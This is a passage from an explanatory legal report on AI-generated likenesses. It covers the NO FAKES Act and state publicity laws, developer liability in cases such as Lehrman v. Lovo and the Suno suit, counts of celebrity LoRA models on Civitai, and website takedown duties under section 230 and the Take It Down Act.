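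If a bakery prints the generated face on a poster and it matches a nurse in Ohio, the bakery isn't liable before it learns of the match, and it can leave the poster up even after she complains. If the face matches a film star's, the bakery would have to take the poster down promptly once it knew. It could leave up a poster that matched a well-known mayor if his face had no market value, because the second condition requires only one of the two facts. A small-print disclaimer that any resemblance is accidental would not count as evidence for the bakery.

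The bill does not settle whether a "coincidental" match depends on the bakery's intentions or on how the model works. The model may have produced the nurse's face because it was trained on her photographs, in which case the match is no accident, though neither she nor the bakery is likely to know that. A test based on intentions would protect nearly every user who names nobody in a prompt, while one based on the model's workings would mean the nurse needed access to the developer's training data to answer the defence. A court would probably look at intentions, since the bakery can at least give evidence about those.

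### Which state laws would survive

The bill would displace state claims that protect voice and likeness "in connection with a digital replica" in an expressive work, but it does not define "expressive work". Advertisements presumably don't qualify, so James's state claims over PlayVision's ad would survive alongside a federal one. The bill would displace only a "cause of action", which normally means a civil claim, so it would probably leave criminal penalties in place.

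An exception would preserve claims over digital replicas under state statutes or common law that existed on 2 January 2025. The replica laws in Illinois and California took effect one day earlier. Holland & Knight (2026) confirm that Tennessee's ELVIS Act would also survive, including the breadth that makes it controversial. A singer in Nashville could therefore use the Tennessee statute, the federal right, or both.

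New York rewrote its 2020 rule on dead performers in December 2025, too late for the exception. If a clone of a dead performer sang a new song, the performer's heirs would probably lose their New York claim and depend on the federal right, which could expire 30 years sooner. A court would also have to decide whether the original 2020 rule could come back into force.

Montana's statute, in force since January 2026, would still apply to advertisements but probably not to songs. Washington's 2026 amendment concerns goods, advertising and fundraising, so most of it would remain valid. States that have only proposed rules for replicas in films and songs, such as Texas and Ohio, could no longer create new claims over those replicas unless they were sexually explicit or election-related.

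The effect on common-law claims is the least certain. California's claim for appropriation of identity existed long before 2025, but a court there might first apply it to a cloned voice in a free song in 2027. The singer would say that the court was only applying an old claim to new facts. The fan would reply that no common-law claim "regarding a digital replica" existed on the cut-off date. The singer's reading seems better, because the exception would otherwise save very little common law, but the wording leaves room for the fan's.

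### Supporters, objectors and the White House

The bill's supporters include companies that might have been expected to oppose it. The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn lists the three large record companies, SAG-AFTRA, Disney and the Motion Picture Association, along with OpenAI, IBM, YouTube and TikTok. Spotify backs a federal standard but says there is "still work to do", and the Digital Media Association, which represents streaming services, wants changes to some provisions. The music publishers' association endorses the bill but also wants protection against unlicensed AI training.

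The film studios' support is surprising, since their own lawyer, Sheffner, argues that the right of publicity has no place in films. Their association's chief executive praises the bill for dealing with "abusive and deceptive" replicas. But the bill does not require deception, so an honest credit would not protect the studio that generated its judge from liability. The studios probably accept this because the bill excludes biographical films and would stop more states from writing their own rules.

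Opponents mainly object to the bill's effect on speech. Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship without targeting the real privacy harms of replicas. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, told Roll Call that platforms would remove too much lawful material and that the bill "fails to deliver the uniform national standard" its sponsors promised. The bill's text supports the complaint about uniformity, because a company that publishes songs nationwide would have to comply with the federal rule and with every older state law that the bill leaves in force.

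Several senators had reservations about the bill but let it out of committee. Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, feared that it could chill free speech and offered to work on the wording. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, thought the substitute was much better but wanted obligations that better suited streaming services, video game developers and user-content platforms of different sizes. Roll Call also lists the Republicans Ted Cruz of Texas and Eric Schmitt of Missouri among those who raised concerns, which were mostly about speech.

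In June, Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* that the Trump administration would accept the NO FAKES Act, the Kids Online Safety Act and federal age verification in return for federal preemption of state AI laws. Blackburn's spokesperson told Roll Call that the senator was leading the talks and described the proposed preemption as limited to certain subjects.

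The committee made a small edit that could matter if the bill joined such a package. The introduced version provided that nothing in "this Act" would displace the older state replica laws, and the substitute changed "this Act" to "this section". The change has no effect in a bill that consists almost entirely of one section. In a longer statute, another section could displace the ELVIS Act without contradicting this one. The drafters may only have wanted language that would fit into a larger bill, but Tennessee's musicians would need to read the rest of the package before relying on the exception.

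The package stalled over the summer. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), Cruz told President Trump that it had no realistic path through the Senate. On 30 September Blackburn tried to pass the NO FAKES Act alone by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips a formal vote but fails if one senator objects. Cruz objected, though he had supported the bill in committee. He questioned whether it might cover the AI-generated images that Trump shares or satire from *The Onion*, and said he was willing to keep working on it. Coons replied that the bill was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is", after hearings and a committee vote.

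After a single objection, the Senate's leaders could still schedule a debate, which would take up floor time and normally need 60 votes to end, or attach the text to a bill that has to pass. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to introduce a fifth version and send it through committee again.

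## When does a model's developer answer for the likenesses it produces?

LeBron James sued PlayVision and its founders over the locker-room ad, but not the company whose video model generated his likeness. To decide whether that company had done anything wrong, a court would need to know how the model came to produce his face. A model may learn what a person looks like from the developer's training data, or a hobbyist or the user may add the person later.

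### How a model comes to depict a particular person

An image generator learns from a large collection of pictures and captions, usually gathered from the internet. In the most common design, the developer adds random noise to the pictures and trains the model to remove it, with the captions as a guide. If many captions contain the name LeBron James, the model learns to associate the name with his face and build, and a user who types it gets a new picture with those features. The developer selected the data, probably without thinking about James, and the user asked for him by name. The model probably would not produce a recognizable likeness of a person who rarely appears in captioned photographs online.

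A hobbyist can add a particular person to an image model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a small set of new pictures. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the numbers that make up the original model unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, which can be saved as a separate file and shared. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) cites guidance recommending 20 to 30 pictures of the subject, and a tutorial that promised results in 15 minutes on a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. The developer published a model that anyone can download, but it usually doesn't know whom people have added, and it cannot enforce a filter on a copy running on somebody else's computer.

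Other systems need no extra training. The user uploads a photograph or a voice sample with the request, and the model, which has already learned how faces or voices vary, reproduces that person's. Binker Cosen, in the Columbia Law School symposium, notes that the voice company ElevenLabs asks for only ten to thirty seconds of audio. The user supplies the identity, and the developer may never have come across the person. But a developer that runs the service on its own computers receives the sample before generating anything, so it can ask for proof of consent, which the publisher of a downloadable model cannot do.

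The new laws on tools mostly concern person-specific models, such as a LoRA file made to reproduce one actress, rather than general models that can depict many people on request.

### 34,439 models of celebrities

Hawkins and his colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute measured how common person-specific models had become by searching Civitai, a website where people share image models, for everything tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439 models, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times. The first appeared in November 2022, the month the site opened, and uploaders added almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone. Four in five were LoRA files.

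Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted a woman, one a man, and two mixed groups. Most of the subjects were actresses and musicians, but some models on the site depicted lesser-known people, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. A publicity law that protects only identities with commercial value might not cover that person.

The researchers also labelled by hand 15,349 models from two popular families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and a second site, Hugging Face. They judged that 2,083 were meant to depict identifiable people. Of these, 96% depicted women, and all but 197 were on Civitai. Such models made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion models and 29% of those based on Flux, which came out in August 2024 and was easier to customize.

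No model description the researchers examined mentioned the subject's consent, although Hugging Face's policy forbade content published without it. Civitai banned suggestive portrayals of real people but did not clearly ban models that could produce them. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy". For ethical reasons the researchers generated no images, so their evidence of sexual use comes from tags and descriptions. Download counts don't measure how many images people made, since a user may make thousands with one file or never open it.

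Enforcement against uploaders looks more promising, because only 2,804 accounts had uploaded a celebrity model, and one of them had uploaded 975. But users had tipped the makers only about $1,500 in total, so a remedy based on tips would recover almost nothing.

*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports a similar count of 33,804 models of real people among 221,304 items on Civitai. Civitai later banned content depicting real people, and investigators suggested that about 5,000 of the models then moved to Hugging Face. A ban on one site also doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

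### When the tool itself is unlawful

Tennessee's ELVIS Act lets a person sue anyone who distributes software or another tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce an individual's photograph, voice or likeness without authorization. The NO FAKES Act would add a federal rule. Under the U.S. Senate text, a company or individual could not offer the public a product or service that fits any one of these descriptions:

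- Its primary design is to produce replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals" without authorization.
- It has only limited commercially significant uses apart from producing such replicas.
- The company markets it as designed to produce such replicas, or someone working with the company does so with its knowledge.

A safe harbor would protect the distributor of any other product from liability for replicas that people make with it, including secondary liability (liability for helping someone else break the law).

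| Product | Tennessee | NO FAKES Act |
|---|---|---|
| General video model | Lawful | Lawful, and the safe harbor applies |
| Voice model of one singer, made without her permission | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| General voice service advertised with her name | Probably lawful as a tool | Unlawful if the ads present it as designed to imitate her |

The general video model would stay lawful even if a quarter of its users asked for celebrities, because most of its use would be for something else. The safe harbor applies even if the developer knows what those users are doing, so the developer could ignore a list of fake videos from James without becoming liable for supplying the model. But the safe harbor covers only the supply of the tool. A developer that also showed its users' clips in a public feed would be displaying replicas and would have to meet the duties of a host. If it used a replica of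 James in its own advertisement, it would be liable as a publisher.

The maker of the one-singer model would have little defence, since naming the file after her makes its purpose obvious. Under the bill senators introduced in May 2026, an individual would owe at least $5,000 for each unlawful product, the same as for a work containing a replica. The fixed sum does not rise with the number of downloads, but it applies to each model separately, so the Civitai user with 975 uploads could have owed almost $4.9 million if every model had depicted a different person and all of them had sued.

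That maker might still have an argument if the subject were a president. The bill covers tools that produce replicas without the authorization of the individual, the right holder "or the law", and it would permit replicas used in satire, so the maker could claim to have built the model for satirists. But people who download the model can use it for anything, and a court could not easily decide in advance whether most of the results would be satire.

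For the advertised service, the outcome would depend on what the ads said and who wrote them. If the company itself wrote "Hear any song in her voice," the ad would fit the federal description. The same line from a paid promoter would also fit if the company knew about it, but not if it came from a customer who posted a tutorial independently. If the ads did fit, the bill, read literally, would remove the safe harbor for the whole service. People the ads never mentioned could then bring claims over replicas of themselves, although they would still have to prove that the company was responsible. Tennessee has no separate rule on marketing, so the ads would count only as evidence of the tool's purpose. But if they used the singer's name without her consent, she would still have an ordinary publicity claim.

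Neither rule would easily cover a service that clones whatever voice the user uploads, since nobody built it to reproduce anyone in particular. A user with a short recording of the singer could get much the same result from it as from the unlawful model, but her voice would enter the service only after the company had distributed it. Congress may reasonably want to protect general services, which have many harmless uses, but people who want to make replicas will probably switch to them.

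### What Lovo promised two voice actors

*Lehrman v. Lovo* tested a developer's liability under much older laws. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice actors in New York, and Lovo sold subscriptions to text-to-speech software called Genny. The facts come from the actors' complaint, which Judge J. Paul Oetken had to accept as true at that stage of the case (*Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, 2025).

In May 2020 an anonymous user of Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work, asked Lehrman to record some scripts. The user told him that the recordings were for "research purposes only" and that the research was internal and academic. Lehrman asked for a guarantee that they would not be used for anything else, received it, and was paid $1,200. Sage had received a similar request in October 2019 from a user who, she alleges, was one of Lovo's founders. He told her that the recordings were test scripts for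 radio ads and that nobody outside the company would hear them. She was paid $400.

In July 2023 the two actors heard an episode of the *Deadline Strike Talk* podcast whose narrator sounded exactly like Lehrman. The producers had used a Lovo subscription. Lovo was selling clones of Lehrman's voice as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman". Kyle Snow appeared in Lovo's promotional articles and tutorials and, according to the complaint, was the software's default voice. After the actors' lawyers objected, Lovo replied that it had permission, that neither voice was popular and that it had removed both. The actors dispute that it removed them.

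They sued in May 2024, and in July 2025 Judge Oetken ruled on which claims could proceed:

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | The Fiverr messages could amount to a binding agreement |
| Sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law | Survived | "Voice" includes a digital clone |
| New York consumer protection law | Survived in part | Lovo may have sold customers commercial rights it did not have |
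| Copyright in a recording by Sage that Lovo played to investors | Survived | Lovo used the recording itself, for promotion |
| Copyright, over training | Dismissed, with permission to try again | The complaint did not explain what training involved |
| Copyright, over the clones' speech | Dismissed | Imitating a recorded sound does not infringe copyright |
| Federal trademark law, over false association | Dismissed | The voices were the actors' product and not a brand |
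| Federal false advertising law | Dismissed | A false claim to hold a licence does not misdescribe the product itself |

The actors also sued for fraud, conversion (the civil equivalent of theft), unjust enrichment and unfair competition. Pollock Cohen's *Voice Actors Can Pursue Some Claims Over AI Voiceovers, US Court Says* (2025), a summary from the actors' law firm, lists none of these among the surviving claims.

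The judge rejected Lovo's main defense to the publicity claim, which was that sections 50 and 51 did not cover digital replicas of living people because New York had passed a separate section on replicas of the dead. New York's highest court had already held in 2018 that a computer-generated image could count as a "portrait" under sections 50 and 51, so the legislature had no need to mention living people again. The judge thought that excluding clones would let companies take people's identities "without restraint". The invented names did not help Lovo either, because the statute protects a voice whatever the seller calls it.

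The ruling could also leave a company open to claims for as long as it sells a cloned voice. A plaintiff has one year to sue under section 51, normally counted from the first publication, and Lovo had published the clones well before May 2023. But a new publication restarts the one-year period, and Genny kept producing new speech in the actors' voices. The judge held that each new clip might count as a new publication.

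The judge was more cautious about trademark law. Lehrman's theory would let him sue a new actor who happened to sound like him, since trademark law does not require intent. Companies can also acquire trademark rights and enforce them against the person concerned or that person's relatives. He thought New York's statute was better suited to balancing the interests involved.

The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI litigation. Lovo again asked the judge to dismiss the case, and he scheduled a hearing for June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo then filed for liquidation, and that the judge halted the case on 28 May. The company listed assets of $245,224 and debts of $17,788, so it seems to have valued the actors' claims at little or nothing.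 Lehrman and Sage hoped to represent every voice actor Lovo had copied, so even if they eventually win, those assets would pay each actor little.

The federal tool rule might not have helped the actors. Lovo advertised that it had built Genny from thousands of voices, so it could argue that nobody had designed the product to imitate Lehrman. The actors would answer that each named voice was a product in its own right. The bill's three descriptions closely follow a 1998 copyright law against devices that break copy protection, but the bill leaves out that law's coverage of a "component" or "part" of a product, which favours Lovo. The actors would have a simpler claim over the clips Lovo published itself, because it knew whose voices it had copied and what it had promised them.

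### Whether training alone uses a person's identity

The publicity claim against Lovo concerned clones that listeners could recognize. A developer might instead train a model on thousands of narrators and sell a voice that sounds like none of them. One of those narrators could argue that the company had used her voice for purposes of trade, since the product would be worse without recordings like hers. California's common-law test also seems broad enough to support her claim, because it covers any use of an identity to the defendant's advantage.

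The developer has the stronger argument that training alone does not violate a narrator's right of publicity, at least under New York law. The state's highest court considers "the quality and quantity of the identifiable characteristics displayed", and training displays nothing. Using the recordings may infringe their copyright, but no customer is paying for a particular narrator's identity. The NO FAKES Act would not change this, as it would cover only publishing replicas and distributing certain tools. Evidence of training would still help a plaintiff whose voice the model did reproduce, because it could show that the resemblance was not accidental.

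Data-collection laws may suit these plaintiffs better. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, for example, requires a company to get written consent before it collects a voiceprint, whether or not anyone ever hears an imitation of the voice. A developer could reply that it trained on recordings without extracting any measurement that identifies the speaker.

Several pending cases may clarify how far a developer's liability extends. In August 2026, MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reported that the two companies had asked federal judges to dismiss claims by book narrators and others who say their voices were used to develop AI systems. The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026) describes similar allegations about users' recordings.

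David Greene, a former National Public Radio host, has a more traditional complaint. He says that Google copied his voice for NotebookLM, which turns documents into podcast-style conversations. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that a California judge overruled Google's demurrer in October, rejecting its argument that Greene would have no legal claim even if all his facts were true. The ruling does not decide whether Google copied him. Google has said that it hired a professional actor for the voice. If so, that actor resembles the newcomer in Judge Oetken's example, who has the right to speak in his own voice. Greene would have a much better case if he could show that Google trained on his broadcasts or sought out someone who sounded like him, as Ford's agency did with Bette Midler. Google cannot shift responsibility to a user, because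 no user chose this voice.

A proposed class action against Suno, a service that generates songs, concerns artists' names and sounds learned together in training. The plaintiffs include the musicians Jason Isbell and David Lowery. *Suno steals Artist Identities, Jason Isbell wants to stop it* (Houghton, 2026) describes the suit as a new front in musicians' dispute with AI companies. Isbell compares Suno to the Borg, the *Star Trek* aliens who absorb other people's identities (Law360, *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*). According to *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026), the plaintiffs say that a user can type an artist's name and get songs, descriptions and cover art that evoke the artist. They rely on the publicity laws of more than a dozen states, not on copyright. The newsletter reported in late November that a judge had let the case continue.

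The word "evoke" could weaken the musicians' claim. A song in an exact clone of Isbell's voice would resemble the Lovo case. A song with his kind of guitar playing and lyrics, sung by a voice that nobody would mistake for his, is closer to Samsung's robot in a wig, and a court that ruled for him over it would come close to giving him rights in a style. Mere evocation would also fall outside the NO FAKES Act's definition of a replica. The musicians' best evidence may be the name, if they can show that Suno's software responds differently to "Jason Isbell" than to a description of his music. Suno could reply that naming a musician is the ordinary way to describe a sound.

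### The permissions companies write for themselves

While these cases proceed, developers have been setting their own rules. OpenAI released Sora 2, a video model, with a social app on 30 September 2025. Users who wanted to appear in videos recorded a short clip of their face and voice, called a "cameo", and chose to share it with nobody, approved people, mutual followers or everyone. They could later withdraw permission and delete any video that included their cameo.

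These controls worked less well for people who had not signed up. OpenAI said it blocked living public figures who had not made a cameo, but it allowed videos of historical figures, and users soon made degrading ones of Martin Luther King Jr. On 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused videos of him. OpenAI said there were strong free-speech reasons to allow depictions of historical figures, but representatives of the recently dead could ask it to stop. This policy helped only heirs who knew about the app and made a request.

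OpenAI's Sora app reproduced the actor Bryan Cranston's face and voice although he had never opted in. On 20 October he, OpenAI, SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies issued a joint statement in which OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards. Cranston had a union and an agency to speak for him and did not need to sue, but a teacher who appeared in a pupil's video would have had to rely on the app's reporting form. The permissions people set in the app never bound other companies, and in March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing the app.

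Licensed voice cloning gives the person whose voice is copied more say, because the company has nothing to sell without the voice. In August 2024 SAG-AFTRA made an agreement with Narrativ, a marketplace for audio advertisements, that lets performers set their own price and approve each advertisement that uses their replica. Rothman objected that California's contract law does not require such approval. ElevenLabs opened a marketplace for famous voices in November 2025, and Michael Caine was among those who agreed to license theirs.

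YouTube looks for replicas after people have uploaded them. In October 2025 it began offering likeness detection to creators who earn money through its partner programme. A creator gives Google an identity document and a short video of their face, and YouTube's software then searches uploads for matches. The creator can review the matches and ask YouTube to remove them, but has to sort the fakes from the real ones because the software also finds genuine clips.

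Binker Cosen objects that such systems seek consent mainly at the start. Synthesia, which makes video avatars, requires a live recording in which the person agrees, so a stranger cannot easily create an avatar of them. After that, the company decides what the avatar may talk about, and its rules on subjects such as legal advice, news and religion depend partly on which subscription the customer buys. Automated filters enforce rules of this kind, sometimes blocking legitimate uses and missing forbidden ones.

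Withdrawing consent is harder than giving it. A man who is losing his speech to illness may want to keep his synthetic voice but stop the company from training other models on his recordings. Some services let users separate the two permissions, but on others he would have to accept both or give up the voice. If he deletes it, the company may remove the replica without removing his recordings' influence on its other models. Companies could reply that this influence is hard to remove from a finished model, which is a good reason to ask for separate consent before training.

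He would also have trouble finding out whether the company had kept its word. Binker Cosen points out that a plaintiff usually needs to get past a motion to dismiss before seeing a company's internal records. Lehrman and Sage lost the first version of their training claim because they had not explained how Lovo trained its software, which they could not inspect.

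## What must websites do about unauthorized replicas?

PlayVision deleted its LeBron James ad from its own accounts, but other people's reposts stayed up on X and Instagram. James could write to everyone who reposted it, including anonymous users. It would be quicker for the two companies to delete every copy, but section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, makes it hard to force them. Under section 230, no "provider or user of an interactive computer service" counts as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. Courts have read this to bar most lawsuits against hosts over what their users post, even if the host refused to delete something after a complaint. The words "or user" also protect people who repost other people's clips.

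One exception to Section 230 is that it does not "limit or expand any law pertaining to intellectual property". A photographer can therefore bring a copyright claim against a host, and James could bring a federal trademark claim. Publicity claims are harder to classify because they come from state law and lawyers disagree about whether the right protects property or personality.

### A security-camera photo divides the courts

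In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the publisher of an adult magazine sued a payment processor and a web host that served websites that had posted its photographs. It claimed violations of its copyrights and of its models' publicity rights, which it held. The Ninth Circuit read section 230's exception for "intellectual property" to cover only federal intellectual property, so the companies were immune from the publicity claim. The court thought that exposing websites to widely varying state laws would defeat Congress's purpose.

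Karen Hepp, a television newsreader in Philadelphia, found that online advertisements, including one on Facebook for a dating app, were using a picture of her taken by a convenience store's security camera. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, ruled two to one that her publicity claim against Facebook could proceed. The majority noted that the exception covers "any law", and that Congress wrote "Federal" or "State" elsewhere in the same subsection when it meant only one of them. But it limited its ruling to Pennsylvania's statute, which it thought protected something like property. The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement.

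A subject who sues a host in a California federal court will therefore probably lose. The teacher whose pupil faked a classroom rant could sue the pupil but not X, and even winning that suit might not get the clip removed. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), California's supreme court refused to make Yelp delete reviews that a lower court had found defamatory. California state courts need not follow *CCBill*, but a subject suing there would still have to show that the host itself had used the likeness. A musician failed to show this in *Cross v. Facebook* (2017), because Facebook had only run ads beside pages that other people had made about him.

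In Pennsylvania, James could use Hepp's argument against a host that ran a fake advertisement. The teacher probably could not, because Pennsylvania's statute covers only commercial or advertising uses of a name or likeness that has commercial value. The statute also exempts advertising media that did not actually know the use was unauthorized. Even a Pennsylvania resident may not be able to use the argument, because hosts' terms of service usually name the courts that will hear disputes. Meta's terms name California's courts, so a judge could transfer a Philadelphia user's case there, where *CCBill* applies.

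Under X's terms, disputes go to court in Texas, where a federal judge has also read the exception narrowly. In *Doe v. X Corp.* (February 2026), a performer sued X because someone had posted copies of his commercial pornography on the site. Chief Judge Reed O'Connor ruled for X partly because of section 230, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *X and XXX (but No XX)* (2026). He held that the exception applies only to claims based on "an established intellectual property right under federal law". In July the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, held that section 230 displaced a state requirement that websites monitor and filter material. A state law requiring hosts to search for replicas would probably face the same objection.

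### The NO FAKES procedure, from notice to return

The NO FAKES Act would avoid this dispute for its own claims by classifying the new right as intellectual property under section 230. Hosts across the country would therefore have no section 230 immunity from federal replica claims. Courts would remain split over older state claims, so a host could follow the federal procedure and still face a claim like Hepp's in Pennsylvania.

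In exchange, hosts would get a safe harbor. A site that mainly shows users' uploads would have to register an agent with the Copyright Office to receive complaints. Search engines, app stores and cloud storage companies could choose whether to register. An upload site that did not register within 90 days of the law taking effect would be presumed not to be making a good-faith effort to comply, which could greatly increase the damages it owed.

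If the act had been in force when people reposted PlayVision's ad on X, James or someone acting for him could have sent X's agent a signed notice identifying him, locating the clip and giving contact details. The sender would also have had to state a good-faith belief that nobody had authorized the use and that none of the exclusions, such as those for news and satire, applied, but would not have had to explain why. X would not have been liable for hosting the clip until it received a notice or a court order, even if its staff had seen the clip, unless it had deliberately avoided receiving one.

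X would then have to remove the clip "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible" and promptly notify both James and the user. The removal deadline is not a fixed number of hours.

X would also have to remove later uploads that matched the clip's digital fingerprint, a code that software computes from a file. The U.S. Senate text defines a fingerprint as distinctive enough to make a false match practically impossible, and it lets the host choose the method. A cryptographic hash would be enough, but it changes completely if anyone crops or recompresses the video, so a fan could evade the simplest filter in seconds.

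In the reported text, this duty covers only matching files that users upload after the host has processed the notice, so James would have to identify the copies already on X himself. Critics have described the duty as broader. Trendacosta writes that hosts would have to filter out anything that might be a replica, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, writes that they would have to find all current and future content containing the replica. But fingerprints match files regardless of why people posted them, so someone who uploaded the whole ad to condemn it would lose that post too.

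The person who posted the clip could contest the removal by sending a counter-notice. Earlier versions of the bill had no such procedure, which the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn describes as a protection for free speech. According to Manatt, the sponsors modelled it on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the 1998 law that governs copyright takedowns. It would require more of users than the DMCA does. They would have to sign on paper before a notary, give their address and telephone number, state under penalty of perjury why they believed the removal was a mistake, and agree to a lawsuit in federal court.

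If X decided to restore the clip, it would send James a copy of the counter-notice and wait at least 14 days. If James sued, the clip would have to stay down. *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026) describes the material as restored if nobody sues within 14 days, but the bill lets the host decide whether to restore it and sets no deadline. Copyright law gives hosts a stronger reason to restore material, because a host that wants protection from the uploader's claims must put it back within 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues.

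Anyone who knowingly made a false statement in a notice or counter-notice would owe $25,000 or, if greater, the injured party's actual damages and legal costs. Failing to consider the relevant questions in good faith would count as knowingly making a false statement. In a letter about the previous bill, the Center for Democracy & Technology and other civil society groups objected that the sender's review need not be objectively reasonable (CDT, 2025). The 2026 text still does not require that.

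A host that followed the procedure would owe nothing. A host outside the safe harbor that had made a good-faith effort to meet its obligations would owe $25,000 for each work containing an unauthorized replica. Without that effort, it would owe $5,000 for each display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work, so 150 displays of one clip would reach the limit. The limit covers only the fixed sum, and the rules on actual and punitive damages for other defendants would apply to hosts too.

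### Forty-eight hours for intimate images

Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required hosts, within 48 hours of a valid request, to remove an intimate image published without consent and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The rule covers AI-generated images. The act made publishing such images a crime as soon as President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. In April 2026, an Ohio man who had used AI to make sexual images of people in his neighbourhood became the first person convicted under it.

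The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal duty. According to the FTC (2026), its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to major platforms including Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Reddit in the week before enforcement began. The FTC also warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which make people in photographs appear naked. ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* reports penalties of up to $53,088 per offence. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), published in September, invites complaints from people whose images are still online after 48 hours. The act does not let these people sue the host.

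| | Copyright (DMCA) | Take It Down Act | NO FAKES Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to remove | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours | As soon as feasible |
| Other copies | No general duty to search | Known identical copies | Matching files uploaded later |
| Counter-notice | Yes | No | Yes, with a notary |
| Return of material | 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner sues | No procedure | Host may restore it after at least 14 days, unless the right holder sues |
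| False notice | Actual damages and legal fees | No specific penalty | At least $25,000 |

Section 230 might still protect a host that misses the deadline. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-Hour Deadline* (2025) argues that hosts keep broad immunity because Congress did not clearly remove it and courts interpret exceptions narrowly. *Doe v. X Corp.* gives this argument some support. Doe sued under a different law, a 2022 statute that lets people sue over intimate images, and Judge O'Connor held that it protects privacy and so falls outside Section 230's intellectual property exception. That reasoning could also apply to the Take It Down Act.

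The FTC can reasonably reply that Congress imposed a specific duty on hosts in 2025, and that a general immunity from 1996 should not make that duty meaningless. The agency may also have a stronger case against a host's reporting system than against a late removal. According to the *2025 Internet Law Year-in-Review* on Eric Goldman's blog, a court in *Doe v. Twitter* recognized an exception to section 230 for defects in how a site lets people report material. A penalty for leaving one image up too long looks more like treating the host as the image's publisher.

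The act also gives hosts little reason to question a request, because a host that removes lawful material in good faith is not liable for doing so (Proskauer, *Take It Down Act Signed into Law*). Minhua Li argues in *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that people acting in bad faith will exploit the lack of a counter-notice, though Congress may have left it out to spare victims further harm.

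### Would hosts remove lawful clips too?

Critics of the NO FAKES Act expect the same problem across a much wider range of speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) signed a letter with the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups warning of a "heckler's veto", in which anyone who dislikes a clip can get it removed. NetChoice thinks the gap between $25,000 and $750,000 will push hosts to remove too much.

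Even the lower figure gives hosts a strong incentive to remove clips that are probably lawful. Suppose a clip would earn a host $50 in advertising, and the host is 99% sure it is lawful satire. Keeping it carries a 1% chance of owing $25,000, an average cost of $250 before legal fees, so a host that cared only about money would remove it.

EFF also argues that a host that wrongly judges a clip to be satire could owe up to $750,000. The bill is unclear on this point. The lower sum applies to a host that has made a good-faith effort to meet "all applicable obligations", which include removing material after a notice. The person depicted could argue that a host that refused had not met its obligations. The host could answer that one reasoned refusal does not undo a good-faith effort to run the system. That seems the better reading, but a cautious host would not want to rely on it. The bill limits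 liability to actual damages if the host had an objectively reasonable belief that the material was not a replica, but it has no similar rule for a host that knows a clip is a replica and reasonably believes it is satire.

The Cato Institute repeats an industry group's estimate that roughly 1,300 uploads could expose a host to more than $1 billion in liability. Passing $1 billion would take 1,334 uploads at $750,000 each, and a host would owe that much per upload only if it had made no good-faith effort to comply and had shown every clip at least 150 times. The estimate is therefore of little use for judging the risk to a host that tried to comply.

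The bill's supporters reply that it already has safeguards. *Fact Check* (2026), from the Council for Innovation Promotion (C4IP), an intellectual property advocacy group, called the fear of over-censorship "speculation" and cited the exclusions for news and satire and the penalty for false notices, which was then $5,000. The 2026 bill raised the penalty to $25,000 and added the counter-notice. Coons told the committee that the result was a "real compromise", according to Roll Call.

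Copyright takedowns offer the best evidence on whether such safeguards work. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield sampled requests from a set of 108 million, nearly all of them automated and sent to Google's web search. About 4% targeted material that plainly did not match the copyrighted work, and nearly 30% were questionable in some way. Among notices to Google's image search, which came mostly from individuals and small businesses, 70% raised serious questions, though that fell to about 37% without one prolific sender. Replica notices would probably resemble the image search notices, because many would come from people upset about pictures of themselves. Hosts also reported that they often removed material to avoid the risk of liability and rarely received counter-notices.

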